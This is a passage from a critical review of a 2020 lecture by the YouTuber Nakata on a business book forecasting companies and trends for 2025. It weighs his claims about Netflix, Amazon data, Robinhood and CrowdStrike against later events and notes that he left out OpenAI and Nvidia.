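Netflix already did something similar with the images advertising its shows. If a viewer likes a certain actor, Nakata says, Netflix puts that actor in the middle of the image, even when the part is minor. He expects the company to go further and make perhaps five endings for a series, so that each viewer gets the one they would enjoy most.

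That is as close as the lecture comes to discussing AI's effect on creative work, and the idea was far from generative AI. In Nakata's version, people write and film all five endings in advance and the software only picks one, whereas a generative system could make a new one. Netflix later lost interest even in the simpler idea, and in 2024 and 2025 it withdrew nearly all of its films and programmes in which viewers chose what happened next.

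Search didn't develop quite as he described either. Users still had to ask, but they began typing long questions into chatbots, and in 2024 Google started putting AI-written answers above its ordinary results in many searches.

Nakata also sees risks in all this data. He explains that Amazon could estimate people's finances from what they buy, then offer loans and insurance to some customers and refuse others. He says the Chinese company Alibaba was already doing this kind of thing with its credit scores. He then describes an imagined "Amazon Mansion", an apartment building where tenants pay less rent if they let the company collect data on how they live. At first he says the place sounds dangerous and would feel like living under surveillance.

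Within half a minute, Nakata changes his mind and argues that people already give Amazon their data every day, so they might as well take the discount. He says that tenants would suffer no actual loss and that the company would not invade their privacy. He offers no evidence for this, and it contradicts what he said two minutes earlier. A tenant would lose something if Amazon refused them a loan because of their data. The switch works well as comedy because he plays the suspicious viewer and then the tempted one, but he ends on the tempted viewer's argument.

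Nakata treats Apple similarly, saying that it wants people to wear its earphones all the time, until humans become a life form with AirPods as standard equipment. He finds this funny and a little grand. He mentions that he uses AirPods himself, which is all he says in the lecture about his own use of such technology.

He leaves out more when he praises Robinhood, which he likes best of the five new companies because it charges no commission and makes buying shares feel like a game. The app also recommends shares based on what its users buy, and he calls this a Netflix for the stock market. He doesn't mention that Robinhood makes money from trading firms that pay to handle its customers' orders, or that a game-like app may tempt people to trade too often. Yet in the same passage he repeats the advice from his earlier lectures to buy cheap index funds, which suits people who want to trade very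 little.

In the lecture, Nakata doesn't discuss AI laws, AI escaping human control, or misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The only regulation he covers at any length is for polluters, who may have to pay for the carbon dioxide they release. These omissions are unsurprising in a lecture on a business book from 2020, and they don't show how he handled the same questions after ChatGPT made them familiar.

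### What the list missed

Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia is among the eleven companies. Nvidia makes the chips on which developers train most large AI models. In October of 2025, the year in the title, it became the first company worth five trillion dollars.

Generative AI was already visible by late 2020. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, that June. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained special rights to GPT-3 a few weeks before Yamamoto's book came out. Microsoft is on the list, and Nakata spends some time on how it recovered from missing the smartphone, but he credits monthly subscriptions and doesn't mention OpenAI.

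Few people outside the field were paying attention to GPT-3 at the time, so it would be harsh to blame Nakata, a general lecturer, for missing it. His promise that viewers could know the future was more of a problem, because he presented the bets of one investor, Yamamoto, as knowledge.

Some of the bets succeeded. Robinhood grew enough to join the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in September 2025, and Shopify also did well. Meat substitutes did badly. Nakata had said that Beyond Meat, a rival of Impossible Foods, was worth a trillion yen, but by October 2025 its shares had fallen below one dollar.

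In a lecture, Nakata praised CrowdStrike because its software stays connected to the cloud and can respond to an attack within minutes. His description was fair, but it gave viewers too simple an idea of the technology. In July 2024, CrowdStrike used the same constant connection to send out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### Advice for viewers

Nakata mostly advises viewers to be well informed. He tells them that knowing these companies will put them ahead of the people around them, and suggests that anyone in the food business start thinking about meat substitutes. Viewers also have some influence on what he covers. He says many asked about Shopify in the comments on his Amazon lecture.

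The preview of the second part has more advice for viewers on how to live in 2025, which is to stop relying on companies, have their own ideas and place themselves in a "structural hole", a sociologist's term for a gap between groups who don't normally talk to each other. Someone who bridges the gap hears news from both sides early and can pass it on. Nakata does something similar when he takes ideas from business books to people who don't read them.

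The first skill on Yamamoto's list is English. Nakata reacts with comic surprise and says many Japanese people can't speak it. He moved to Singapore the following year and later said he did so to learn English. That was in line with the book's advice, though the book may have had nothing to do with his decision.

The video ends with an advertisement for PROGRESS, Nakata's online community, where members could post videos and join monthly video meetings. Its 3,700 members each paid 980 yen a month, for a total of about 3.6 million yen before costs. Nakata therefore earned money from his lectures about the future and also directly from viewers who wanted to prepare for it.
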